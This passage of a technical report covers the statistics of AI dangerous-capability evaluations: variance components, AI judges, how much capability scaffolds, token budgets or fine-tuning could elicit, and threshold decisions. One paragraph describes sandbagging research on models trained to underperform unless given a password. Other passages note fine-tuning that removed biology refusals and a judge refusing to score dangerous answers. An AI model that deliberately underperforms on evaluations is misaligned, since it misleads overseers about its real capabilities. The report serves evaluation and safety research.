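All these designs are based on the pilot's variance components as if they were exact, but the pilot's estimate of the scaffold component was 0.005, 0.018 or 0.040, depending on the prior. If the other components stayed the same, the $25,120 design would have a standard error of 6.7, 9.4 or 12.7 points, respectively. With 52 tasks, the evaluator would need three, seven or fifteen scaffolds to bring the standard error to 7 points.

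She can deal with this by repeating the projection for many sets of components drawn from the posterior, then choosing the cheapest design that meets the target in, say, 80% of them. If that design costs too much, she can build scaffolds one at a time and re-estimate the component after each. After a few more scaffolds, she would know whether she needs seven or fifteen.

Using only a few scaffolds also makes the usual margin of error too narrow. The factor of 1.96 assumes that the evaluator knows the standard error. If nearly all of the error comes from differences between three scaffolds, the correct factor is close to 4.3, from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Messing found that with about three levels of a facet, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80–90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the fitted model, restored coverage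 to 95%.

Pilot studies are better at showing which facet to spend money on than at predicting the final error. In one of Messing's tests, a pilot with 30 items and three prompts predicted the error variance of a larger study to within 6% for one scoring method, but underestimated it by 26% for another. It ranked the main variance components correctly for both. The pilot used a subset of the larger study's data, so a pilot with new data might do worse.

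An evaluator may have only an older model when she plans the test. In Messing's simulations, using components from a noisy, cheap model to project the error variance for a steadier frontier model gave errors of 127–154%. Projecting in the other direction gave errors of 55–59%. The projection still recommended the wrong improvement in only 9–13% of cases.

### Total evaluation error

Messing calls the combined uncertainty from items, prompts, judges, temperatures and repeats "total evaluation error", and projects it for different evaluation designs on several benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability. The closest is AILuminate, which tests whether models answer hazardous requests safely. Three AI judges each classified 141 answers eight times under every combination of five prompts and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgments that cost about $12.

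In the test described earlier, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 0.5%. The second figure doesn't measure how much prompt wording affects the model that answers the requests.

Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many scores. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, required 120 times as many scores as the simplest one and reduced the error by only a further 3%.

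The April 2026 version of the paper divides the variance differently, attributing 43.9% to disagreements between judges over particular answers instead of to differences in how strict they are overall. Adding answers averages out these disagreements, but not differences in overall strictness. That version projects that doubling the answers would cut the error variance by 38.7%. Adding judges helps with both sources of variance.

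On MMLU, where a program checks the answers, prompts contributed only 2.7% of the variance, and differences between questions contributed much more. Messing reports that a projected design halved the estimation error compared with standard single-prompt testing at the same budget. But the pool had only 200 questions, so the standard designs left money unused once every question had been asked, while in the projected design that money went to testing other prompts. An evaluator with thousands of unused questions would gain less from the method.

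Adding items can also make a reported interval less trustworthy, because the interval gets narrower while the error from using a single prompt and judge stays the same size. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. In the invented hacking example, an interval based on the 40 task averages has a coverage of about 71%. With 400 tasks, coverage falls to about 30%.

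Messing's simulation in the April version of the paper shows the same decline, with coverage of the simplest interval falling from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing enlarged some of the components to make the problem easy to see, so these figures are not typical of real benchmarks. A later version reports a milder fall, to 78%.

### AI judges on dangerous capability tasks

Judges matter most when a test asks for written answers. In AISI's question-and-answer evaluations, these answers are typically 100–400 words long, and software can do most of the grading. For such tests the judge is another facet, which adds at least two terms to the projection formula, $\sigma^2_j/n_j$ for differences in strictness and $\sigma^2_{tj}/(n_tn_j)$ for disagreements over particular tasks.

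Suppose AI judges graded the tasks in the invented example, with a judge variance component of 40 squared points and a task × judge component of 120. The standard error of the rotated 160-run design would rise from 6.9 points to 9.5 with one judge, or to 7.9 with three. Extra judges can grade the existing transcripts, so adding them requires no new runs and costs far less than adding another scaffold.

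Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how far one judge limits a ranking. Nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems to questions from general chat benchmarks, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. If one judge scores unlimited questions, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mj}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{mj}$ is the interaction between model and judge. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, this ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges in the analysis. It rose to 0.798 when Anand left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 25 to five. An evaluator therefore has to state which judges she would accept before a reliability figure means anything.

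A better marking guide can raise reliability as much as adding judges. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which has a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed on matched material fell from 18 to three. With that template, a reliability of 0.75 required either two judges and 30 questions or one judge and 77 questions. A reliability of 0.78 required either three judges and 30 questions or one judge and 209. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

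Anand also asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Messing found that the choice of judge mattered more in pairwise comparisons. Relying on one judge raised the error variance by 23% when judges rated the political leaning of single answers and by 101% when they compared pairs.

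The two results partly measure different things. Anand's ceiling concerns rankings, so it leaves out a judge's general tendency to favour one side of the comparison, whereas Messing's error variance includes it. A threshold decision has to account for this bias, because if a developer's threshold is "better than the protocol an expert wrote", a judge who undervalues the expert's protocol raises every model's score.

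Agreement with human experts is a useful check on an AI judge, though experts also disagree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) measured agreement on 101 professional tasks graded against detailed rubrics, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two AI judges scored about 0.60 against the experts and a third scored 0.54, while the experts scored 0.59 against each other. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found AI raters less reliable than human raters on essays. With two tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

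An AI judge may refuse to score dangerous material, a problem that doesn't arise with essays. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges with two human raters and found similar agreement, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. If a judge refuses the most dangerous answers and the evaluator drops them, the average score will understate the model's capability. The evaluator should give those answers to another judge or a human expert.

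As with prompts, adding judges can't remove an error they all share. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose having humans grade some of the same answers and estimating each judge's bias as part of the main analysis. Their statistical model can also include a judge's preference for particular models and its disagreements over particular items. They demonstrate it only on simulated data, but evaluators can fit it with the HiBayES software.

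### Finding the number for a given case

No single number of tasks, prompts, scaffolds or runs suits every case, because the sources of error and the prices differ. Most of the error comes from the scaffold in the invented hacking test, from the judges on AILuminate, and from the questions on MMLU. An evaluator can find the numbers for her own case as follows.

1. She writes down the claim and sets a target standard error. A score close to the threshold needs a smaller one.
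2. She runs a crossed pilot with repeated runs, preferably on the model under review. For usable estimates on short questions, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, plus a second judge if AI does the scoring. Long agent tasks may force her to use fewer.
3. She checks that the repeats are real. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of repeats, which would have made the run component look like zero.
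4. She calculates the limit L for the prompts, scaffolds and judges she already has. If its square root is above the target, she has to add to one of those facets or narrow the claim.
5. For each affordable number of scaffolds and judges, she solves for the number of tasks, adds up the cost and picks the cheapest design.
6. She repeats step 5 with larger values for the components that the pilot estimated poorly. If the answer changes a lot, she spends the next part of the budget on new levels of that facet.
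7. After the main evaluation, she re-estimates the components from all the data and reports the standard error she actually achieved, which may be larger than the projection.

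## Estimating how much capability the evaluation failed to elicit

A design projection lets an evaluator plan how precisely to measure a model's average score, but attackers can look for a better-than-average scaffold, pay for longer runs or train the model further. The elicitation gap includes everything a specified user could gain over the measured score in these ways.

### Naming the user, the budget and the access

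How much capability an evaluation failed to elicit depends on the user, because different users can change different things. A novice with a chat subscription can change only the prompt. A programmer who calls the model from their own software can also build a scaffold and pay for longer runs. A group that has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can train it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning). A measured score of 30% might be close to the best the novice could achieve but far below what the group could.

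If C is the set of configurations that the user could find and afford, and S(c) is the model's expected score in configuration c, the gap is

$$G = \max_{c \in C} S(c) - S_{\text{measured}}$$

A scaffold, however effective, does not count toward the gap for a user who would never think of it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) similarly defines what a model can attain as its expected success rate given the tasks, available information, environment, scaffold and budget. It treats that rate as a property of the configuration, not of the model alone.

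In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more capability an attacker on a small budget could elicit. They assumed the attacker had the model's weights and eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, but no outside help. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open model, solved an average of 58% of 36 Intercode hacking challenges in single attempts. The best technique within the budget was to have the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure and try again. This raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

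Much of that gain comes from retrying, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Against such a target, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found takes far more compute. The gap is therefore smaller when the same attacker spends the same $36 against the login page.

### The best of ten scaffolds

In the invented hacking pilot, the model averages 30% and the scaffold component is 0.006, so the effects of scaffolds have a standard deviation of 0.077, or nearly eight points. Suppose those effects follow a normal distribution. The expected score with the best of n scaffolds is then

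$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + d_n\,\sigma_s$$

where $d_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Scaffolds tried | $d_n$ | Expected score with the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.51 |

An attacker who can pick the best of ten scaffolds scores 42% on average, so the gap from scaffolds alone is 12 points above the evaluator's expected 30%. Averaging over the same ten would cut the scaffold part of her standard error from 7.7 points to 2.4, but it would not change that expected score.

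The result depends heavily on the scaffold component. With the three estimates that different priors gave (0.005, 0.018 and 0.040), the expected best of ten is 41%, 51% or 61%. The bottom row of the table also depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, which no pilot of this size can check. (Starace's gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA don't settle the matter, because chance inflates the difference between the best and worst observed scores.)

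An attacker who can tell whether an attack worked doesn't need to choose one scaffold. They can try all ten on each target, which also lets them benefit from the interaction between task and scaffold. On average, this does at least as well as ten attempts with one scaffold, which solve about 56% of tasks in this example.

### Why the best observed score is too high

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows which scaffold is best. Anyone who has to find out by testing will tend to choose a scaffold that is good but also scored well partly by chance. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scaffolds on the same 40 tasks, five times per task, using one prompt and ignoring its effects. Because the tasks are the same, their general difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining noise in each scaffold's score comes from how well it fits these tasks, with a variance of 0.020/40, and from chance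 differences between runs, with a variance of 0.086/200. Together they add about 0.0009 to the variance of 0.006 that comes from real differences between scaffolds.

The observed scores therefore have a standard deviation of √0.0069, or 0.083, and the highest of the ten is 0.30 + 1.54 × 0.083 = 0.428 on average. Real differences make up 87% of the observed variance (0.006/0.0069), so on average 87% of the highest score's lead over the mean is real. The corresponding true score averages 0.30 + 0.87 × 0.128 = 0.411, which is 1.7 percentage points below the observed score.

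In a smaller test, the bias can change the threshold decision. With ten tasks and one run of each, the best observed score averages 50%, while the chosen scaffold's true score averages only 37%. An evaluator with a 50% threshold might conclude that the scaffold was dangerous. An attacker who tested scaffolds this little would also choose one with a true score of 37% on average, so the description of the user has to include how much testing they can do.

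The evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. If she splits the 40 tasks in half, the scaffold she chooses has a true score of 0.404 on average, less than a point below that of the scaffold she would have chosen using all 40. But for a claim about similar tasks, scoring the chosen scaffold on 20 tasks instead of 40 raises the standard error from 5.6 points to 8.0. If she followed the International Network's advice and used 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, only 8 to 12 would remain for scoring, and the standard error would be 10 to 13 points.

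With so few tasks, she can instead use each half twice. She chooses a scaffold on half A and scores it on half B, then does the reverse and averages the two scores, so the result draws on all 40 tasks. She may end up choosing a different scaffold on each half. The average then measures the performance of the search rather than of one scaffold, which is what she needs to know about an attacker who would run the same search. Challenges with the same underlying flaw should go in the same half, or the choice could still be tailored to the tasks used to score it.

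Wei and colleagues used such a split when they let the model redesign its own scaffold. They showed the model only its scores on 54 development tasks and tested the designs on the other 36. But they then reported each technique's best result on those 36 tasks, so the reported scores still partly reflect luck.

### A larger token budget

Attackers who can't build a better scaffold may still be able to buy more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested how much that helps. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks under two feedback conditions, with five runs of each task in every combination, or about 23,900 runs in total. The benchmarks are SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench (software work at the command line) and HealthBench (medical conversations), so this part of the study measures dangerous capabilities only by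 proxy.

All the models used the same ReAct scaffold, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Whenever a run's record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part so it could continue. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, though an AI judge stopped it if it kept submitting the same one. In one condition, the model learned whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, what the answer scored. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement.

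The table shows how much the average score rose as the budget increased from the largest that published evaluations typically use to the study's own limit. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
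| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Two benchmarks gained about 12 points from more tokens and the other three gained almost nothing, but only part of this difference comes from the subject. TerminalBench gained little because its typical budget was already large and the study added only 37% to it. Per tenfold increase in tokens, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post on the same research, starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

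HealthBench scores seem insensitive to the token budget, since every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked the medical knowledge or whether the scaffold and the AI judge hid further gains. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is also uncertain, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain is equivalent to solving 1.4 more of them. The large gains varied greatly between models, with spreads of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam.

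Part of that variation is related to the model's age. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models' scores generally kept improving at larger budgets. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, so an evaluator who keeps the budget constant to make scores comparable may miss part of the increase in capability. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared several models at different token budgets and found that their ranking can also change with the budget.

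### Hacking scores that were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed existing results on two hacking tests, which measure a dangerous capability directly. These results are not part of the crossed experiment, because they cover different models and only the condition with feedback. On the 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

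A curve counts as "still improving" here if it rises by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a generous definition. Other results suggest that the rise matters. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work from March 2026 with the testing company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the same pattern, with no levelling off, for seven models released up to February 2026 and tested on two simulated networks.

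The benefit of a larger budget depends on the type of security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose steadily with the money spent on each challenge. When agents searched logs to investigate attacks as defenders, the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls.

A small token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often closest to a real attack. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

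AISI expresses the effect of the token budget as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the time horizon rises from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in this set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation. Some of the newest models succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens. Giving these models a larger budget on the same tasks would reveal little, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

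Evaluators and attackers can both afford large token budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of the 71 challenges would cost about $3,600. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget evaluators can afford, they should report the score as a lower bound and publish the curve.

Irregular suggests judging how far an attacker would go by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an example from AISI, a model's success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If a 50-million-token run costs $10 and shorter runs cost proportionately less, one success costs $8 at the small budget and up to $33 at the large one. A criminal who would accept any victim should choose the small budget and make many attempts.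 Someone who wants to break into one well-defended network may need the large budget, because short runs might never succeed there.

### Whether an attacker would know they had succeeded

In every hacking run, the model was told whether its answer was correct, so the effect of this feedback on the hacking scores is unknown. In the main experiment, feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting further answers added 25 points to the success rate with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, further answers added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

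Even the lower figures overstate what some users would get. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no feedback. Someone who receives 12 answers without knowing which is right hasn't obtained the solution. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't fall, because models kept their correct answers. In a small trial, another AI model picked the right answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

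Feedback is usually realistic for hacking because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an attacker who decrypts a message or gains access to a database can see that the attack worked. Unlimited submissions are realistic only against a private copy of a program, so scores measured with them overstate how well a model would do against a live network.

A novice can't quickly check written advice about a pathogen, so the evaluator should give the model no feedback and score only the answer the novice would act on, which is probably the last. If the specified user is a trained biologist who can spot some of the errors, the realistic score lies between the scores with and without feedback.

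### Fine-tuning

Some abilities don't appear however long the run is, because the model refuses or has never learned to use what it knows. An attacker who has the weights can change this by fine-tuning the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b for biology and hacking before the company released the weights. They based the training on what an attacker might do with technical expertise, specialist data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

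Biology scores rose considerably after fine-tuning. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Some of the improvement on the biology tests came from removing refusals and some from greater ability, especially in searching the web. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

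The same approach achieved little in hacking. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried, such as training on another model's successful solutions, added more than four points. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, which its earlier training had already targeted.

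Millions of dollars thus produced a smaller gain here than $36 did in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Wei and colleagues used a weaker model on easier challenges and included the benefit of repeated attempts in the gain. Repeated attempts would have helped gpt-oss too. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once in 367 tries. They consider that many tries feasible for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws, but a deterrent to one who must stay unnoticed on a live system.

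According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers based their decision on the fine-tuned versions and concluded that even this training didn't bring the model to the company's "High" capability level in either field. That conclusion covers only what the team tried. Wallace and colleagues list several methods the team didn't try, including more elaborate scaffolds, a larger and more varied training set, and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

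### Testing the methods on a known ability

Nobody knows the best score an ordinary model can attain, so evaluators can't check how much of it their methods recovered. Researchers have therefore trained models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They measure the model's full ability with the password, then test how much of it each method recovers when the password is absent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that prompting was unreliable on such models, whereas fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

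These results are encouraging for evaluators who can fine-tune, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that abilities may be unusually easy to elicit from models like these. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier test models in general. If almost any method works on a test model, success there is little evidence that a method will work on harder cases. Failure is more informative, because an evaluator whose prompts can't recover an ability she knows is there has little reason to trust them on a new model.

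Fine-tuning may reveal an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the two can look identical from outside, because a model with an unused ability and a model without it may start with the same score and both improve with training. The paper proposes measuring, in bits, how much generally useful information the model absorbs from the training data. Both kinds of improvement count toward the elicitation gap if the user could bring them about. However, an ability that is already present may need only a few examples, so people with little money or data could elicit it.

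### Two figures that are easy to misread

A comparison from software engineering suggests a gap of almost 30 percentage points. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's own simple scaffold, while the best public leaderboard entry known to use the same model reached 62.2%. This was not a controlled experiment. The simple scaffold had three tools, a limit of 50 messages and no techniques designed for this benchmark. Leading entries typically give the model more compute and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests.

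The 62.2% is also the best of many public attempts, so it may include some luck, and other developers may have tuned their scaffolds on the benchmark's own tasks. It is reasonable evidence that a simple scaffold can miss a great deal of capability, but not an estimate of how much a hacking evaluation misses.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. For January 2026, they forecast 55% with little elicitation and 66% with a lot, compared with 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. They think the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because far fewer people had worked on raising scores there. A small known gap can therefore mean either that the simple scaffold was good or that nobody had tried hard to beat it.

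The April 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers, reports a figure that can also be mistaken for an elicitation gap. The median paper tested a model that was 10.85 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. This lag is the distance between two models, whereas the elicitation gap concerns one model under different conditions. A paper can have no lag but a large gap if it tests the newest model badly, or a large lag but a small gap if it tests an old model very well. Adding the 10.85 points to a hacking score therefore would not correct it for poor elicitation.

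The audit obtained the full text of 4,766 of the 18,574 papers that met its criteria, though the smaller number is sometimes given as its total coverage. Among the full-text papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% stated whether the mode was on. Readers of the others can't tell whether the model had a fair chance to show its capability, let alone estimate how much the evaluation failed to elicit.

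### Techniques nobody has tried

Variance components describe how scores vary only across conditions like those in the pilot. If all ten scaffolds lose track of the early part of a long run, the pilot contains no information about how much a better memory would raise scores. The best-of-many calculation has the same weakness, because it can extend the results from ten scaffolds to 200 only if the 200 are of the kinds the evaluator already has.

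A pilot can miss how much a larger token budget will help later models. AISI reports that until late 2025, many models' performance levelled off early, and a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. An evaluator who varied the budget in a pilot during that period could have found almost no effect and fixed the budget at a low value. The next models could use 10 to 50 times as many tokens productively, especially once the scaffold summarised old material for them, and the pilot's variance components would not have predicted this.

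Small losses in elicitation can also compound. *Frontier Lag* gives an example in which nine aspects of elicitation, such as tools and prompting, each retain 95% of the model's ability. If the losses are independent, the evaluation elicits only 63% of that ability (0.95⁹). The real loss could be smaller, because one technique can make up for the lack of another, as when a longer run compensates for a poor prompt.

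The evaluator can at least record how the best score on held-out tasks rose with the hours her team spent on elicitation. If the score rose five points in the last week, another week would probably have raised it further. If it stopped rising, the team had run out of useful ideas, though a different team might have more. She can ask a second team to try, publish a list of the techniques neither team tried, and repeat the test when a promising new one appears. The safety margin has to cover any capability that remains unelicited, and how much remains is a matter of judgement.

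## Deciding whether a model is below a capability threshold

Before choosing a safety margin, the evaluator has to work out how far sampling error might have lowered the score. Suppose the model in the invented hacking pilot scored 30% and the threshold is 45%. The model's true average over all acceptable conditions may be below the threshold, or the evaluator may have picked unusually hard tasks and a poor scaffold.

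### Why ranking reliability is the wrong standard

A generalizability coefficient describes how well a test separates the models in a group, so it changes with the group. Suppose the error variance for ranking is 50 squared percentage points. If the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the coefficient is 400/(400 + 50), or 0.89. If the group contains only the newest models and the standard deviation is 5 points, the coefficient falls to 25/(25 + 50), or 0.33, even though the test and the model under review are the same. Lee and Harris (2025) note in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group tested, while standard errors are relatively insensitive to it. Hardy and colleagues add that a benchmark may have ranked an older, more varied set of models reliably and still fail to separate today's best ones.

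Ranking also leaves out the main effects of tasks and scaffolds, which can matter for a threshold. Hardy and colleagues estimated variance shares from raw scores on GAIA. With one scaffold and all 165 tasks, those shares imply a reliability of about 0.33 for ranking models but only 0.04 for their absolute scores. The 0.04 figure depends heavily on the prior, because GAIA had only two scaffolds. Without priors, the shares imply 0.32 for ranking and 0.22 for absolute scores.

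### The index of dependability for a cut-off score

Robert Brennan and Michael Kane devised an index for tests with a cut-off score, λ. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives it as

$$\Phi(\lambda)=\frac{\sigma^2_m+(\mu-\lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_m+(\mu-\lambda)^2+\sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Here μ is the average universe score of the models in the population, σ²ₘ is the variance of their universe scores, and σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. The index is close to 1 if the models' universe scores are typically far from the cut-off compared with the error. If μ equals the cut-off, the formula reduces to the ordinary index of dependability, Φ.

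This index is better suited to a threshold decision, because it includes absolute error and the distance from the cut-off. But that distance is measured from the population's average, and our model's score of 30% isn't in the formula. With one prompt, one scaffold and five runs of each of the 40 tasks, the absolute error variance is 113 squared points. In a population that averages 20% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the index for a 45% threshold is 850/963, or 0.88. In a population of stronger models that averages 42% with a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 34/147, or 0.23. Our model could belong to either population, so the index could be 0.88 or 0.23 with the same evidence about our model.

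Brennan illustrates the problem with real blood pressure measurements. Researchers measured 40 people in a laboratory, and their systolic pressure averaged 124 against a cut-off of 120. With two readings per person, the standard error was 3.4 and the index is 0.92, mainly because most people's pressure was well above or below the cut-off. But for someone whose true pressure is 121, the standard error is more than three times the distance to the cut-off, so two readings provide almost no evidence of which side that person is on.

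*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that earlier research on writing tests established that dependability depends on the design and the population as well as the test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that Φ(λ) does not estimate how often decisions to pass or fail a response based on an AI judge's score are correct.

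We can adapt Kane's error-tolerance ratio to a single model. The ratio is the standard error divided by the tolerable error, which the investigator may define to suit the purpose. For our model, the natural tolerance is the 15 points between its score and the threshold, so the ratio is 10.6/15, or 0.71.

### An upper bound on one model's score

To rule out the threshold with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs a ratio below 0.61. This is because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, and 1/1.645 is 0.61. Equivalently, she can calculate a one-sided upper bound and check that it is below the threshold:

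$$U=\bar X+1.645\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

The factor is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because she is guarding only against a true average that is too high. The table applies the formula to an observed score of 30%, using the standard errors from the design projections.

| Calculation | Standard error | Upper bound | Below 45%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 runs, treating runs as independent | 3.2 points | 35.3% | Yes |
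| The same 200 runs, clustered by task | 5.8 points | 39.5% | Yes |
| The same 200 runs, including every facet | 10.6 points | 47.5% | No |
| 480 runs with three prompts and four scaffolds, including every facet | 6.7 points | 41.1% | Yes |

The first three rows use the same data, but only the third leaves open the possibility that the model reaches the threshold. An evaluator who treated the runs as independent would report that the model was almost ten points below the threshold, but if she accounted for prompts and scaffolds, she couldn't tell whether it was below.

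A bound of 47.5% doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold either. The matching lower bound is 12.5%, so the data are also consistent with a model that is far below it. The evaluator can collect more evidence or recommend the safeguards without it. But if she keeps adding conditions and stops as soon as the bound falls below 45%, her real risk of error is higher than 5%, because she has had several chances to get a low score by luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends publishing the sampling plan and the decision rule before the evaluation starts.

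With two scaffolds, one prompt and five runs of each of the 40 tasks, the standard error is 8.6 points and the bound is 44.1%, just below the threshold. That margin is too small to rely on. Lee and Harris stress that the standard error usually varies with the true score, and pass-or-fail results vary more at 45% than at 30%. If every variance component grew in the same proportion, a model that really averaged 45% would score 30% or less about 5.4% of the time, slightly more often than the evaluator meant to allow.

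A higher observed score can make the test impossible to pass with 40 tasks. At 38%, the standard error has to be below 7/1.645, or 4.3 points, which means a variance below 18.1 squared points. If the 40 tasks are a sample from a larger domain, the choice of tasks alone contributes 900/40, or 22.5, so no number of scaffolds, prompts or runs will bring the upper bound below 45%. With three prompts and ten scaffolds, she would need about 115 tasks.

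### Why few scaffolds call for wider intervals

All of these bounds assume the standard error is known, but the pilot had only three scaffolds. One-sided bounds need the same t-distribution correction as two-sided margins. If all the error came from differences between three scaffolds, the standard error would be multiplied by 2.92 instead of 1.645.

In the example, much of the error comes from tasks, and 40 tasks are enough to estimate that part fairly well. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard method for combining variance estimates of unequal quality, therefore gives factors between those two values. If we treat the components that involve prompts as known, the bounds change as follows.

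| Design | Normal bound | Wider bound |
|---|---|---|
| One scaffold, one prompt, 200 runs | 47.5% | 51.2% |
| Two scaffolds, one prompt, 400 runs | 44.1% | 45.8% |
| Four scaffolds, three prompts, 480 runs | 41.1% | 42.0% |

The two-scaffold design no longer rules out the threshold, but the 480-run design still does. The approximation is rough with so few scaffolds, though, and it uses the pilot's estimate of 0.006 for the scaffold component. With the estimates from the three priors tried earlier instead, the normal bound for the 480-run design is 41%, 44% or 49%, so the decision depends on the prior unless she tests more scaffolds.

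### Missing a dangerous model or restraining a harmless one

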